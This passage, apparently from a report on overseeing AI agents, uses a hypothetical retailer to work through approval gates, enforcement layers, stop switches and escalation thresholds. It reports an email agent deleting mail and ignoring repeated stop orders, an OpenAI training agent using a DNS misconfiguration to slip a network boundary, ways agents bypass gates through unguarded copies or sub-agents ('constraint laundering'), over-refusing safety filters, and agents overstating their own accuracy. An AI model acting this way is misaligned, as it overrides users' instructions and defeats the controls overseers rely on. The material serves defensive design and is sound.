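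There is little evidence for cumulative limits. In a simulated purchasing task, Besanson found that slowing an agent down after it exceeded a limit for a period reduced overruns by 89.5% compared with relying on policy rules alone. The simulation tests the mechanism under controlled assumptions, so it is weak evidence of how much money such a limit would save in practice.

Totals also miss harmful combinations of different actions. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to open web pages, but a web address can carry a customer's details to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi used recorded agent runs to test a rule that, once an agent has read data, requires approval for any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule would have paused all 29 successful attacks that they could link to a particular action, while a simpler rule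 that required approval for every write would have paused 18. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web pages as a possible way to send data out, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of attack. For the retailer, a similar combination is a change of email address followed by a change of delivery address, which often means that someone has taken over the account.

### The retailer's actions

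The table applies this to the retailer. The thresholds are invented, and a real retailer would set them from its own losses.

| Action | Window for undoing it | Treatment | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | Run freely | Logged-in customer's account only |
| Send an order update | None after delivery | Run freely | Only to the address on file |
| Change the delivery address, order up to $200 | Until the parcel leaves the warehouse | Run and review afterwards | Waits for approval if the account's email address changed in the past 24 hours |
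| Change the delivery address, order above $200 | Until the parcel leaves the warehouse | Wait for approval | One order per request |
| Refund up to $200 to the card that paid | Until midnight settlement | Run and review afterwards | Waits for approval above $200 per customer, or $500 per delivery address, in 30 days |
| Refund above $200, or any amount to another card | Until midnight settlement | Wait for approval | Never more than the price paid |
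| Close an account at its owner's request | 30 days, because deletion is delayed | Run and review afterwards | Waits for approval if the account holds more than $50 in credit |
| Erase an account's data immediately | None | Wait for approval | One account per request |
| Make the same refund to 2 to 1,000 accounts | Until midnight settlement | Wait for a manager to approve the full list | $100,000 in total |
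| Change more than 1,000 accounts, or the agent's own permissions | Varies | Never allow | None |

Under these rules, the customer with the broken $180 coffee machine gets a refund without waiting, unless they have already had one that month. Order updates go out without approval, even though nobody can unsend them, because a mistaken update does little harm. Refunds to a different card always wait for approval, because the request could come from a customer whose card has expired or from a thief who has taken over the account. The manager who handles the kettle recall approves a list that shows each customer and amount, so they may notice an $1,800 refund for a $180 purchase, though the harness should reject it anyway.

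### Official guidance and the cost of caution

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. An automated filter removes requests that violate policy before a person sees them, which serves roughly the same purpose as the retailer's bans. The main difference is that AWS requires approval for every irreversible action, however small, and the retailer's order updates would not qualify to run on their own.

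Separate security guidance from AWS is stricter. Its baseline requires one reviewer even for low-risk writes. All 2,000 of the retailer's hourly actions are writes, so following the guidance would take the hundred reviewers calculated earlier. A reviewer may approve a narrowly defined pattern once so that later matches go through without review, but the guidance treats financial transactions as higher-risk and would exclude them from this option or require regular reconfirmation. The retailer's handling of small refunds therefore departs from the guidance. It is closer to one of the arrangements in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, in which an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Lorikeet's *How to safely let AI take actions in backend systems*, a vendor's guide to customer-service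 agents, gives first-time refunds under $50 as an example of what can run without approval.

Too much caution can measurably reduce how well agents complete tasks. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) tested a filter that refused any action without a good enough way to reverse it. On simulated retail tasks, the filter lowered the average scores of five of the six models tested. The score of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The filter blocked that model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times and to exchange them 103 times, though many of these actions were probably what the customer wanted. On airline tasks, four of the six models scored higher with the filter, but in a further test with one of them, a version that refused nearly every change did about as well as the full filter. The airline gains may therefore have come from refusing more often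 rather than from judging reversibility well. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the filter prevented.

An approval gate is less drastic than a refusal, because a reviewer can let the honest returns through. But each request takes up the reviewer's attention, and sorting by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce the number of requests. Across 1,209 harmless recorded runs, Waghmare and Sufi found that their scheme would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under the rule that required approval for every write. Requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have reduced the number to 1,087, but it would have paused just 9 of the 29 attacks. The agents had no pre-approved budget, so these figures don't show how many requests a budget would prevent.

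Lowering the retailer's refund threshold would quickly overload its reviewers. Suppose that 1,200 of its 2,000 hourly actions are refunds and 2% of those exceed $200. The rule for large refunds then sends reviewers 24 cases an hour, which leaves them time for 36 others. If the retailer lowered the threshold to $100 and 12% of refunds exceeded it, reviewers would get 144 refund cases an hour, more than twice what three people can handle. Most of the additional cases would come from honest customers with a broken appliance, and the dangerous ones would be harder to spot among them.

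## Enforcing the gate outside the model's instructions and keeping a working stop

The retailer has decided to hold refunds above $200 for a reviewer. It can enforce this rule through the model's instructions, the harness, or the payment service. In February 2026, a safety researcher at Meta relied on instructions to restrain an email agent, but the instructions failed.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. It worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, the agent was archiving old email from other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

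The agent started trashing and archiving mail without showing Yue a plan. She was following from her phone and asked it at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 (screenshot of the chat reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". It stopped only when Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes.

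Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists only an attempt to delete emails. Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored much of it.

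Yue's own explanation is context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. This would explain why the instruction worked in the small inbox and failed in the large one, but CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, points out that the public record doesn't independently confirm her explanation. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question repeated the rule, putting it back into the model's context.

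The loss of the original instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop, because her stop messages were new. They may have waited in a queue while commands ran, as typed corrections do in Claude Code, or the model may have read them and carried on. In either case, Yue's approval rule and her attempts to stop the agent depended on the model reading a message and acting on it.

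### Three places for the rule

Instructions are the easiest place to add a rule, even after launch, because it only takes editing some text and testing the agent again. They can also cover situations that no programmer could define exactly, such as a customer who seems confused about what they are agreeing to. But compaction can drop an instruction, the model can misread it, and a customer can write a message designed to override it. Besanson calls a regulatory limit found only in the prompt "an aspiration" rather than a constraint.

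Telling the model about the limits is still useful because an agent that knows them makes fewer requests that the harness will refuse or send to a reviewer. Besanson treats this as a gain in efficiency rather than safety, because the model can be wrong about whether a rule applies, and the rule can change between planning and acting.

The harness can enforce the rule whatever happens to the model's context. It compares the amount in the tool call with $200 and holds the call if the amount is higher. This fails if the agent can get the same result another way. Yue's agent worked by running shell commands, so a gate on a tool named "delete email" would not have stopped a command that deleted email. The gate also fails if the agent can change the harness's settings or start an unguarded copy of itself, as one Codex configuration file allowed. Adding a gate after launch requires finding every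 route to the action and changing any software that expects an immediate result.

The service that performs the action can also refuse it. If Yue had given her agent a credential that could read mail but not change it, the agent could have made every suggestion she wanted without deleting anything. The retailer could give its agents a credential that allows refunds of up to $200. When a reviewer approved a larger refund, the review software would issue a single-use approval for that order, amount and card. The payment service would pay only if the request matched the approval, so an approval for $450 could not be used for a refund of $4,500.

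This arrangement fails if the agent can get a broader credential, as happened at PocketOS. The payment service also has no access to the conversation, so it can't check whether the customer asked for a refund. Of the three, this arrangement usually takes the most work to add late. The retailer would have to find every program that uses the old credential, give each a narrower one, and revoke the original. If the payment company doesn't support such limits, the retailer would also have to build an intermediary service to enforce them.

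Besanson ranks the places in the same order, from instructions (weakest) to controls outside the agent's own software (strongest), and argues that an agent can't get around a tool that refuses. That holds only if the tool is the only route to the action. Even a network boundary can have a gap. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, describes how an agent in an OpenAI training environment exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot in September 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers.

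The retailer will probably need all three places, because its rules depend on different information:

| Rule | Where to enforce it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never refund more than the price paid | Payment service | The order record is enough to check it |
| Refunds above $200 wait for approval | Harness holds the request, payment service requires the approval | A fault in the harness alone can't release the money |
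| An address change waits if the email address changed in the past 24 hours | Harness | The check needs the account's recent history |
| The agent never changes its own permissions | Credential | The agent doesn't need this power for any task |
| Check that the customer understands what closing an account means | Instructions | Nobody can write an exact test for it |

### Checks before, during and after an action

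Besanson's design, SARC (state, action space, reward and constraints), specifies where in the loop each kind of rule belongs. The first three terms come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by maximising a score. Constraints are limits that apply whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Hard constraints forbid an action, soft constraints allow a breach with a stated penalty, and escalation constraints hand control to a person. The specification of each constraint must include its source, its kind, the exact test, where the system applies the test, and what happens when the test finds a problem.

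Besanson explains why a penalty in the agent's score can't always replace a hard constraint. Suppose a risky action earns a reward G if it goes well and incurs a penalty M if it breaks the rule, which happens with probability ε. The safe alternative earns zero. On average, the risky action earns (1 − ε)G − εM, which is positive when ε is below G/(G + M). With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 999, an agent that maximises its score will accept any risk below one in a thousand. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero. Accepting a small risk may be sensible when a mistake is easy to repair, so the argument matters most for actions that must never happen.

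SARC enforces constraints at four points. In the retailer's kettle recall, they would work as follows:

1. The **pre-action gate** checks each refund before the harness sends it. It rejects a refund larger than the price paid and holds the whole job until a manager has approved the list.
2. The **action-time monitor** watches the job while it runs. It can interrupt it if the running total passes the approved sum.
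3. The **post-action auditor** compares the accounts before and after each step. If a refund has gone to the wrong card, the auditor can't prevent that payment, but it can block the next one.
4. The **escalation router** takes cases from the other three, sends them to the right person, records the decision and returns it to the loop.

In Besanson's purchasing example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager. If the manager refuses, the agent makes a new plan. If nobody answers in time, the system denies the order and ends the run. A manager can also change the order, but the changed version has to pass the gate again. A second check would help the retailer too, because a reviewer correcting a refund to $180 could type $1,800 by mistake.

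Besanson wants these checks to be ordinary code wherever possible, because asking another language model adds delay and brings back the unpredictability the check is supposed to limit. That is good advice for a spending limit, but ordinary code can't easily recognise a plausible lie about a broken coffee machine. Anthropic's classifier is a model, and it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. Code seems better for rules that someone can state exactly, and a model may be better for the rest.

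SARC also produces a log that another program can compare with the rules. For every recorded action, the program checks who authorised it and whether the system applied each relevant rule at a permitted point and gave the specified response. The program does not need access to the model. But an action that bypassed the harness may not appear in the log, so the retailer should compare its log with the payment company's records every day and treat any refund that appears only in the payment records as a sign that the gate can be bypassed.

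### Besanson's simulated test

Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task, using 50 random seeds to vary the runs, and compared it with four simpler arrangements: auditing after the fact, filtering the model's output, writing rules into the workflow, and using "policy-as-code" alone, in which a general-purpose program evaluates rules written in files.

With exact rules, SARC carried out no action that broke a hard constraint. This result confirms that the program worked as designed, but it follows by construction, because an exact check runs before every action and blocks every violation. Any other system with the same check in the same place would do equally well.

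The 89.5% drop in soft-limit overruns was also partly predictable, because SARC slowed the agent down after an overrun and policy-as-code alone did not. Besanson attributes the drop to that slowdown, not to any general superiority of SARC. Adding the same slowdown to the policy-as-code version would presumably remove much of the difference.

In further runs, Besanson made the rules misclassify some actions or made the enforcement fail. The results were consistent with the claim that the remaining violations depend on errors in the checks rather than on how many chances the task offers to break a rule. In a live system, both the error rate and the number of attempts would matter. If the retailer's gate missed 2% of the 20 dangerous actions an hour, about ten a day would get through, and twice as many would if the attempts doubled.

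Writing exact rules is a harder problem, which the simulation doesn't cover. The retailer can state "above $200" exactly, but it can only approximate "to someone who has hijacked the account" with signs such as a recent change of email address.

### Passing limits to sub-agents

When an agent delegates work to another agent, or sub-agent, a limit that works for a single agent can fail. Suppose the retailer's chat agent can refund up to $200 on the logged-in customer's orders. It passes refunds to a payments agent that serves the whole company and can pay up to $5,000 on any order. If the payment service checks only the payments agent's credential, a customer who deceives the chat agent could receive $3,000. Besanson calls a similar failure "constraint laundering", in which an agent avoids a rule by passing the work to an agent the rule doesn't cover.

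Besanson's solution is to let an action use only the permissions that every agent in the chain shares. If A₀ is the set of permissions of whoever made the original request and A₁ to Aₖ are those of the agents that follow, the permissions at the end of the chain are

A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ

where ∩ means "what both sets contain". Adding another agent can shrink this set but never enlarge it. In the example, the payments agent could pay up to $200 on that customer's orders, or more with a reviewer's single-use approval. If the agents have no permissions in common, the work stops.

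The mathematical guarantee that permissions can't grow holds only if every tool checks the permissions passed down the chain. A single tool that accepts the sub-agent's own credential instead breaks the guarantee.

Sub-agents may also lack the information to apply an inherited limit. If the payments agent receives only an order number and an amount, it can't check how much the customer has received in refunds over the past 30 days. Besanson's rule is to apply the limit at the last point in the chain where the information is available. In this example, the chat agent's harness would check the total before handing over the refund.

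When a limit applies to total spending, an agent and its sub-agents have to draw on one shared total, as the retailer's agents do for the 30-day limit. Otherwise, a chat agent with $200 left to spend could start five sub-agents that each inherit a $200 limit, and together the five could spend $1,000 without any of them exceeding its own permissions.

The log should record the whole chain, including who made the request, which agent planned the action and which carried it out. A summary such as "the system issued a refund" would not show whether anyone had the authority to order it. Sub-agents can also bring back instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or document. Besanson recommends labelling outside text with its source, so that the harness can hold or block serious actions that depend on text from untrusted sources.

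### A stop that works without the model

Approval gates cover only actions that someone wrote a rule for. When agents go wrong in an unexpected way, an employee needs a stop control that can halt them whether or not they read or obey a message. Yue's stop control was on the Mac mini, so she couldn't use it from her phone.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that halting a research job's output takes at most 35 seconds from the order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does this, which tracks and stops model jobs across the company's research computers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission,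 and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as ended. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

The stop works whatever researchers have written into their programs, because it acts on the software every job needs to get model output. The retailer could do something similar by sending all its agents' model requests through one service with a stop switch. Employees should be able to operate the switch from a phone, using a login the agents can't access.

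At 2,000 actions an hour, the retailer's agents would take about 19 actions in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the order to stop. 日本時事新聞 reports that in OpenAI's September incident, monitoring detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The retailer's agents would take 5,000 actions in that time. The retailer therefore has to measure the time from the first bad action to the last, and practise stopping the agents to find out how long it takes. It could shorten that time by letting reviewers stop the agents without asking a manager.

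Cutting off the model's output doesn't end commands that are already running. If Yue's agent had started a script that deleted mail in a loop, the script could have carried on without the model. A full stop for the retailer would take four steps:

1. Refuse all new tool calls in the harness and cut off the model's output.
2. Revoke the agents' credentials at the payment service and the other systems they use.
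3. End the running processes and cancel any queued jobs.
4. Check the payment company's records for refunds made after the stop.

Revoking credentials stops a script that the employee has overlooked, as long as the service acts on the revocation at once. Some services accept a revoked credential until it expires, so the retailer should use credentials that expire within minutes.

It also has to decide what counts as a safe state, as driverless-car companies do when they design a car to stop at the roadside. For the retailer, this could mean paying no new refunds, leaving delivery addresses unchanged and telling waiting customers that an employee will reply. If the stop interrupts the kettle recall after 430 of 900 refunds, the log must record which customers have been paid, or a restart could pay some of them twice. The harness also needs to save each interrupted run so staff can finish it.

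Control Room blocks model output for the jobs it covers if it fails or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. This prevents an agent or attacker from escaping the stop by disabling it, but a fault in Control Room also interrupts those jobs. The retailer could limit the disruption by blocking only refunds, address changes and account closures during such a fault, while still letting agents look up orders. Separate switches for a single conversation, a single tool and the whole fleet would also help, since an employee who can only shut down all customer service may wait too long to do it.

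## Setting the point at which a case goes to a person

The harness can hold any refund for a reviewer, but the retailer has to decide which ones. Its $200 limit was a guess. The retailer can choose a better limit by comparing what a review costs with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### The basic rule

Suppose that a review costs c, a wrong action costs w, and the agent's proposed action has a probability p of being right. If the harness lets the action through, the average cost is (1 − p)w. If it sends the action to a reviewer who always decides correctly, the cost is c. Review is therefore cheaper when c < (1 − p)w, which is the same as

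p < 1 − c/w

The retailer pays its reviewers $40 an hour, so a three-minute case costs $2. If a wrong action costs $100, the threshold is 1 − 2/100, or 98%. An action that is 97% likely to be right has an expected loss of $3, which justifies a $2 review. At 99%, the expected loss is only $1, so a review isn't worth the money. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower average cost, as long as the estimated probability of the action being right is accurate.

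Even a threshold of 98% lets most of the retailer's actions go ahead without review, because only 20 of the 2,000 actions each hour are dangerous. An action picked at random is therefore 99% likely to be right. Reviewing all of them would cost $4,000 an hour and prevent at most $2,000 in losses, so review saves money only if the retailer can pick out the riskier cases. In the earlier example, 16 of the 60 escalated cases were dangerous, so the average escalated case was only 73% likely to be right. The other 1,940 actions included 4 dangerous ones, so they were on average 99.8% likely to be right, which is above the threshold.

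The threshold also rises with the amount at stake, from 90% if a mistake costs $20 to 99.8% if it costs $1,000. A single confidence cutoff for all refunds would therefore send reviewers too many small ones and too few large ones. The cost of a mistake should include staff time and lost customers as well as the money paid out. The rule suits losses that the retailer can absorb many times over. A ban is safer if the retailer couldn't absorb the loss even once.

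### Reviewers who miss mistakes

The basic rule assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. The following extension allows for mistakes they miss. It is simple arithmetic added here, not a result from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's paper.

Let h be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches. An escalated action then costs c for the review plus (1 − p)(1 − h)w for the mistakes that the reviewer misses. This is less than (1 − p)w when

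p < 1 − c/(h·w)

In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, h was 13.6%. With a $2 review and a $100 mistake, the threshold falls from 98% to 1 − 2/13.6, or about 85%. The table shows how the threshold changes with the cost of a mistake. The 75% column matches the reviewers in the earlier example, who stopped 12 of 16 dangerous cases.

| Cost of a wrong action | Reviewer catches all | Reviewer catches 75% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
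|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 90% | 87% | 26% |
| $100 | 98% | 97% | 85% |
| $1,000 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.5% |

Reviewers who catch fewer mistakes should see fewer cases, because their reviews save less. If an action is 90% likely to be right and would cost $100 if wrong, its expected loss is $10. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes would reduce that loss by $1.36 on average, but the review costs $2. Skipping the review is cheaper but leaves the full $10 expected loss. If the retailer's reviewers were this weak, it would do better to refuse such actions, delay them or cap the amount than to let them through.

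The extension also assumes that both costs are known, that reviewers catch the same share of mistakes in every kind of case and at any volume, and that they never refuse a good action. In practice, reviewers will refuse some honest refunds, which makes each escalation more expensive and lowers the threshold further.

It also assumes a reviewer is always free. When the queue is full, each new case displaces another, so the retailer should rank cases by the loss a review would prevent. A $2,000 refund with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $20, so a reviewer should see it before a $300 refund with a 5% chance of being wrong, which has an expected loss of $15.

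*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a similar rule for a model that can hand its work to a stronger but fallible model. Once the first model has finished, it should hand over if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's accuracy, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of a wrong answer. With q at 95%, and γ and L at the same $2 and $100, the threshold is 93%. The two rules differ because Shaikh's stronger model answers the question from scratch, while the retailer's reviewer checks a proposal. Shaikh's rule fits better if reviewers reopen the case and decide it themselves.

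### Calibration

Both rules need a good estimate of p. An agent is calibrated if its estimates match the results, so that about 90% of the refunds it rates as 90% likely to be right are right. Researchers usually summarise this as calibration error. They group actions by stated probability, then average the gap between stated probability and actual success rate across the groups.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent that overstates its chance of being right by a constant amount behaves as if the threshold were lower by that amount. Suppose the retailer's agent adds five percentage points to every estimate. With a 98% threshold, it would escalate only actions whose true chance of being right was below 93%. An action at 94% would go through without review, with an expected loss of $6, when a review would have cost $2.

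Besides being calibrated, the agent's estimates need discrimination, meaning that they are higher for right actions than for wrong ones. If the retailer's agent reported 99% for every action, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 1% of the actions are dangerous. But its estimates would be useless for choosing which cases to send to a person, since a thief's refund would get the same score as an honest customer's. Researchers measure discrimination by taking pairs of one success and one failure and counting how often the success has the higher score. With random scores, this would happen half the time.

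The harness can use past results to correct poor calibration. If actions rated 95% were right only 80% of the time, it can treat a rating of 95% as 80%. But this correction keeps the actions in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applied such a correction to a model whose confidence was higher on average in runs that failed. The model's calibration error fell almost to zero, but only because the correction turned nearly every estimate into the same number.

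High thresholds are also hard to check. Among 100 actions rated 98% likely to be correct, the retailer should expect two mistakes, and four could easily be bad luck. The retailer would need to check several hundred cases to tell a true accuracy of 98% from one of 96%.

### Whether models escalate at the right point

In April 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models' escalation decisions match their accuracy and the stated costs. They asked eight models from four families to predict recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest canceled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labeled a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth set of tasks, on moral dilemmas, served as a check.

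Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, the prompt included a clue with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared clues of different accuracy to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

This threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its predictions even if the clue were always right. Model size and family didn't predict the threshold, since GPT-5-nano's was 91%, far above that of the larger GPT-5-mini. The prompts in this part didn't include costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one of these models with another could see its review queue grow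 several times over or nearly disappear.

They then removed the clue and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxicity condition. The retailer should therefore check calibration separately for refunds, address changes and account closures.

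Telling models how much worse a wrong action was than an escalation helped some of them. When a wrong action was four times as bad, a model should have acted only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 64.7% of the time without this information, 75.8% with it, and 87.1% when it also had more room to reason. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved with the information alone, from 62.0% to 63.9%, but reached 78.8% with both.

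Training on worked examples of the cost calculation raised Qwen3.5-9B's score to almost 100%, even on the film task, which was left out of the training. But the prompts still included the accuracy figure. When it was removed, the trained model generated its own, usually too high, and its score fell to about 84% on the two tasks tested. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it fell to between 48% and 68%. The model had learned to apply the formula but not to estimate its own accuracy. The retailer doesn't need a trained model to apply the formula, because the harness can do it in one line of code.

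These were yes-or-no predictions by models that newer ones now outperform, so the method matters more than the exact thresholds. The retailer can run the same test on its own agent, using past cases with known results.

### Stated confidence and other signals

The easiest way to estimate p is to ask the agent. The retailer could also use the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens (words or parts of words) it generates, or its behaviour, such as hedging. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and poorly calibrated on another.

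Stated confidence can be far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked another agent built on the same model how likely each solution was to be correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which had solved 35% of the tasks, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had solved 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which had solved 27%.

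Asking the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell about equally for good and bad solutions, so correcting the original estimates with past results would have worked better. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad solutions, which would make them more useful for choosing which cases go to a person. With only 100 tasks, though, that difference could be due to chance.

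Counting the steps an agent has taken is sometimes a better way to predict whether it will succeed than asking the agent. Lin and colleagues had two small open-weight models carry out simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps and state at each step how likely they were to succeed. They then paired moments from successful runs with moments from failed ones. Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence was higher for the successful run in 53% of pairs, while an estimate based only on the number of steps so far ranked 76% of pairs correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 29% and 77%. Both models were most overconfident near the end of long runs, when a warning would have been most useful.

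Step counts worked because failing runs on these tasks tended to continue until they reached the limit. On short research questions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro answered in fewer than three steps on average, the step count barely distinguished failing runs from successful ones, and stated confidence did so better. The retailer would have to test both measures on its own conversations.

Combining signals may work better than choosing one. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model to predict whether an LLM was right about whether content broke a platform's rules, using token probabilities, stated confidence and a flag for inconclusive cases. For GPT-4o-mini on a set of text posts, combining the signals cut the estimated cost to $38, from $132 with the best single signal, and cut escalations from 331 to 148. Never escalating would have cost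 $127, slightly less than using the best single signal.

For most models, token probabilities contributed the most, but leaving out stated confidence still raised costs by roughly 5 to 15%. The gains were smaller on a set of videos, where some models didn't benefit. The method also needs past decisions with known answers, about 3,500 for the text posts. Bachar and colleagues assumed that a review cost 64% as much as a mistake, compared with 2% in the retailer's case, so their savings are a poor guide to the retailer's.

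Their inconclusive flag also distinguished cases that lacked evidence from cases that the rules didn't cover. If a photo of a broken machine is missing, the retailer can ask the customer for it. But when the refund policy doesn't mention refurbished machines, whoever writes the policy needs to decide how to treat them, and that decision would settle later cases too.

Training can make stated confidence more useful. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the final result of each task. On simulated household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. In a separate experiment with recorded runs, token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence before training, but worse afterwards. The trained model could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail,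 but was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A similar agent might help the retailer hand over difficult conversations early, but would be less useful for spotting a bad refund in a routine conversation.

### Knowing when to ask

An agent may also lack information that only a person has. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice such gaps. The benchmark, which the data company Scale AI published in April 2026, has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. Human annotators planted 1,131 gaps in them, usually three to five per task. Some gaps are missing information, such as how short a "quick pit stop" in a motor race has to be, and others are ambiguous or contradictory instructions.

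Agents discover most of these gaps while exploring the code or the database, because the task alone doesn't reveal them. An agent can then ask a simulated colleague a question. The colleague gives the missing information if the question targets one of the planted gaps, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

The benchmark's Ask-F1 score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that it asks about. The formula is

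Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each target a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. If it had found the same four gaps with five questions, its recall, precision and score would all be 80%. An agent that asks about everything therefore scores poorly, as does one that never asks.

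Every model in the main comparison performed much worse when it had to decide when to ask for missing information. On SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% with full information and 39.3% when it had to decide when to ask, counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. It asked about 61.2% of the gaps in its information, and 54.3% of its questions were relevant, which gives an Ask-F1 of 57.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3% on the same tasks and asked about 14.0% of the gaps. On software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

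Some failures happened because the agent didn't notice a gap, and others because it noticed one and carried on without asking. Trinh and colleagues had a model classify 20 SQL failures in which Claude Opus 4.6 had the question tool available but pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 8 of this small sample, the agent submitted its answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong.

Newer models do much better. On 5 December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, Grok 4.7 at 76.0 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. The scores appear to be percentages of all tasks solved within three attempts, because the weakest models' scores closely match that measure in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but 24 on the paper's combined measure, so comparing leaderboard scores with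 each other is safer than comparing them with the April results.

Newer versions don't always score higher on this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 35.3, below Opus 4.7's 41.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3, below GPT-5.5's 39.7. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both pairs, so the declines may not be real, but the retailer can't assume that an upgrade will improve its agent's questions.

Training can improve a model's questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 120 tasks from one field at a time. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. *HiL-Bench*, Scale AI's summary of the work (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points in SQL and 17 in software engineering, and that the share of tasks solved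 also rose. Training on one field improved questions in the other too, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of SQL problems. Each test used only 30 new tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The benchmark covers only part of what the retailer needs. Information is missing from every task, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would interrupt a person when nothing is missing. It also doesn't test for deception. A thief who has taken over an account can supply the order number, the address and a believable story about a coffee machine. The agent would then have nothing to ask about, and could pay the thief even if it had scored 100% on the benchmark.

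### When more escalation lets more danger through

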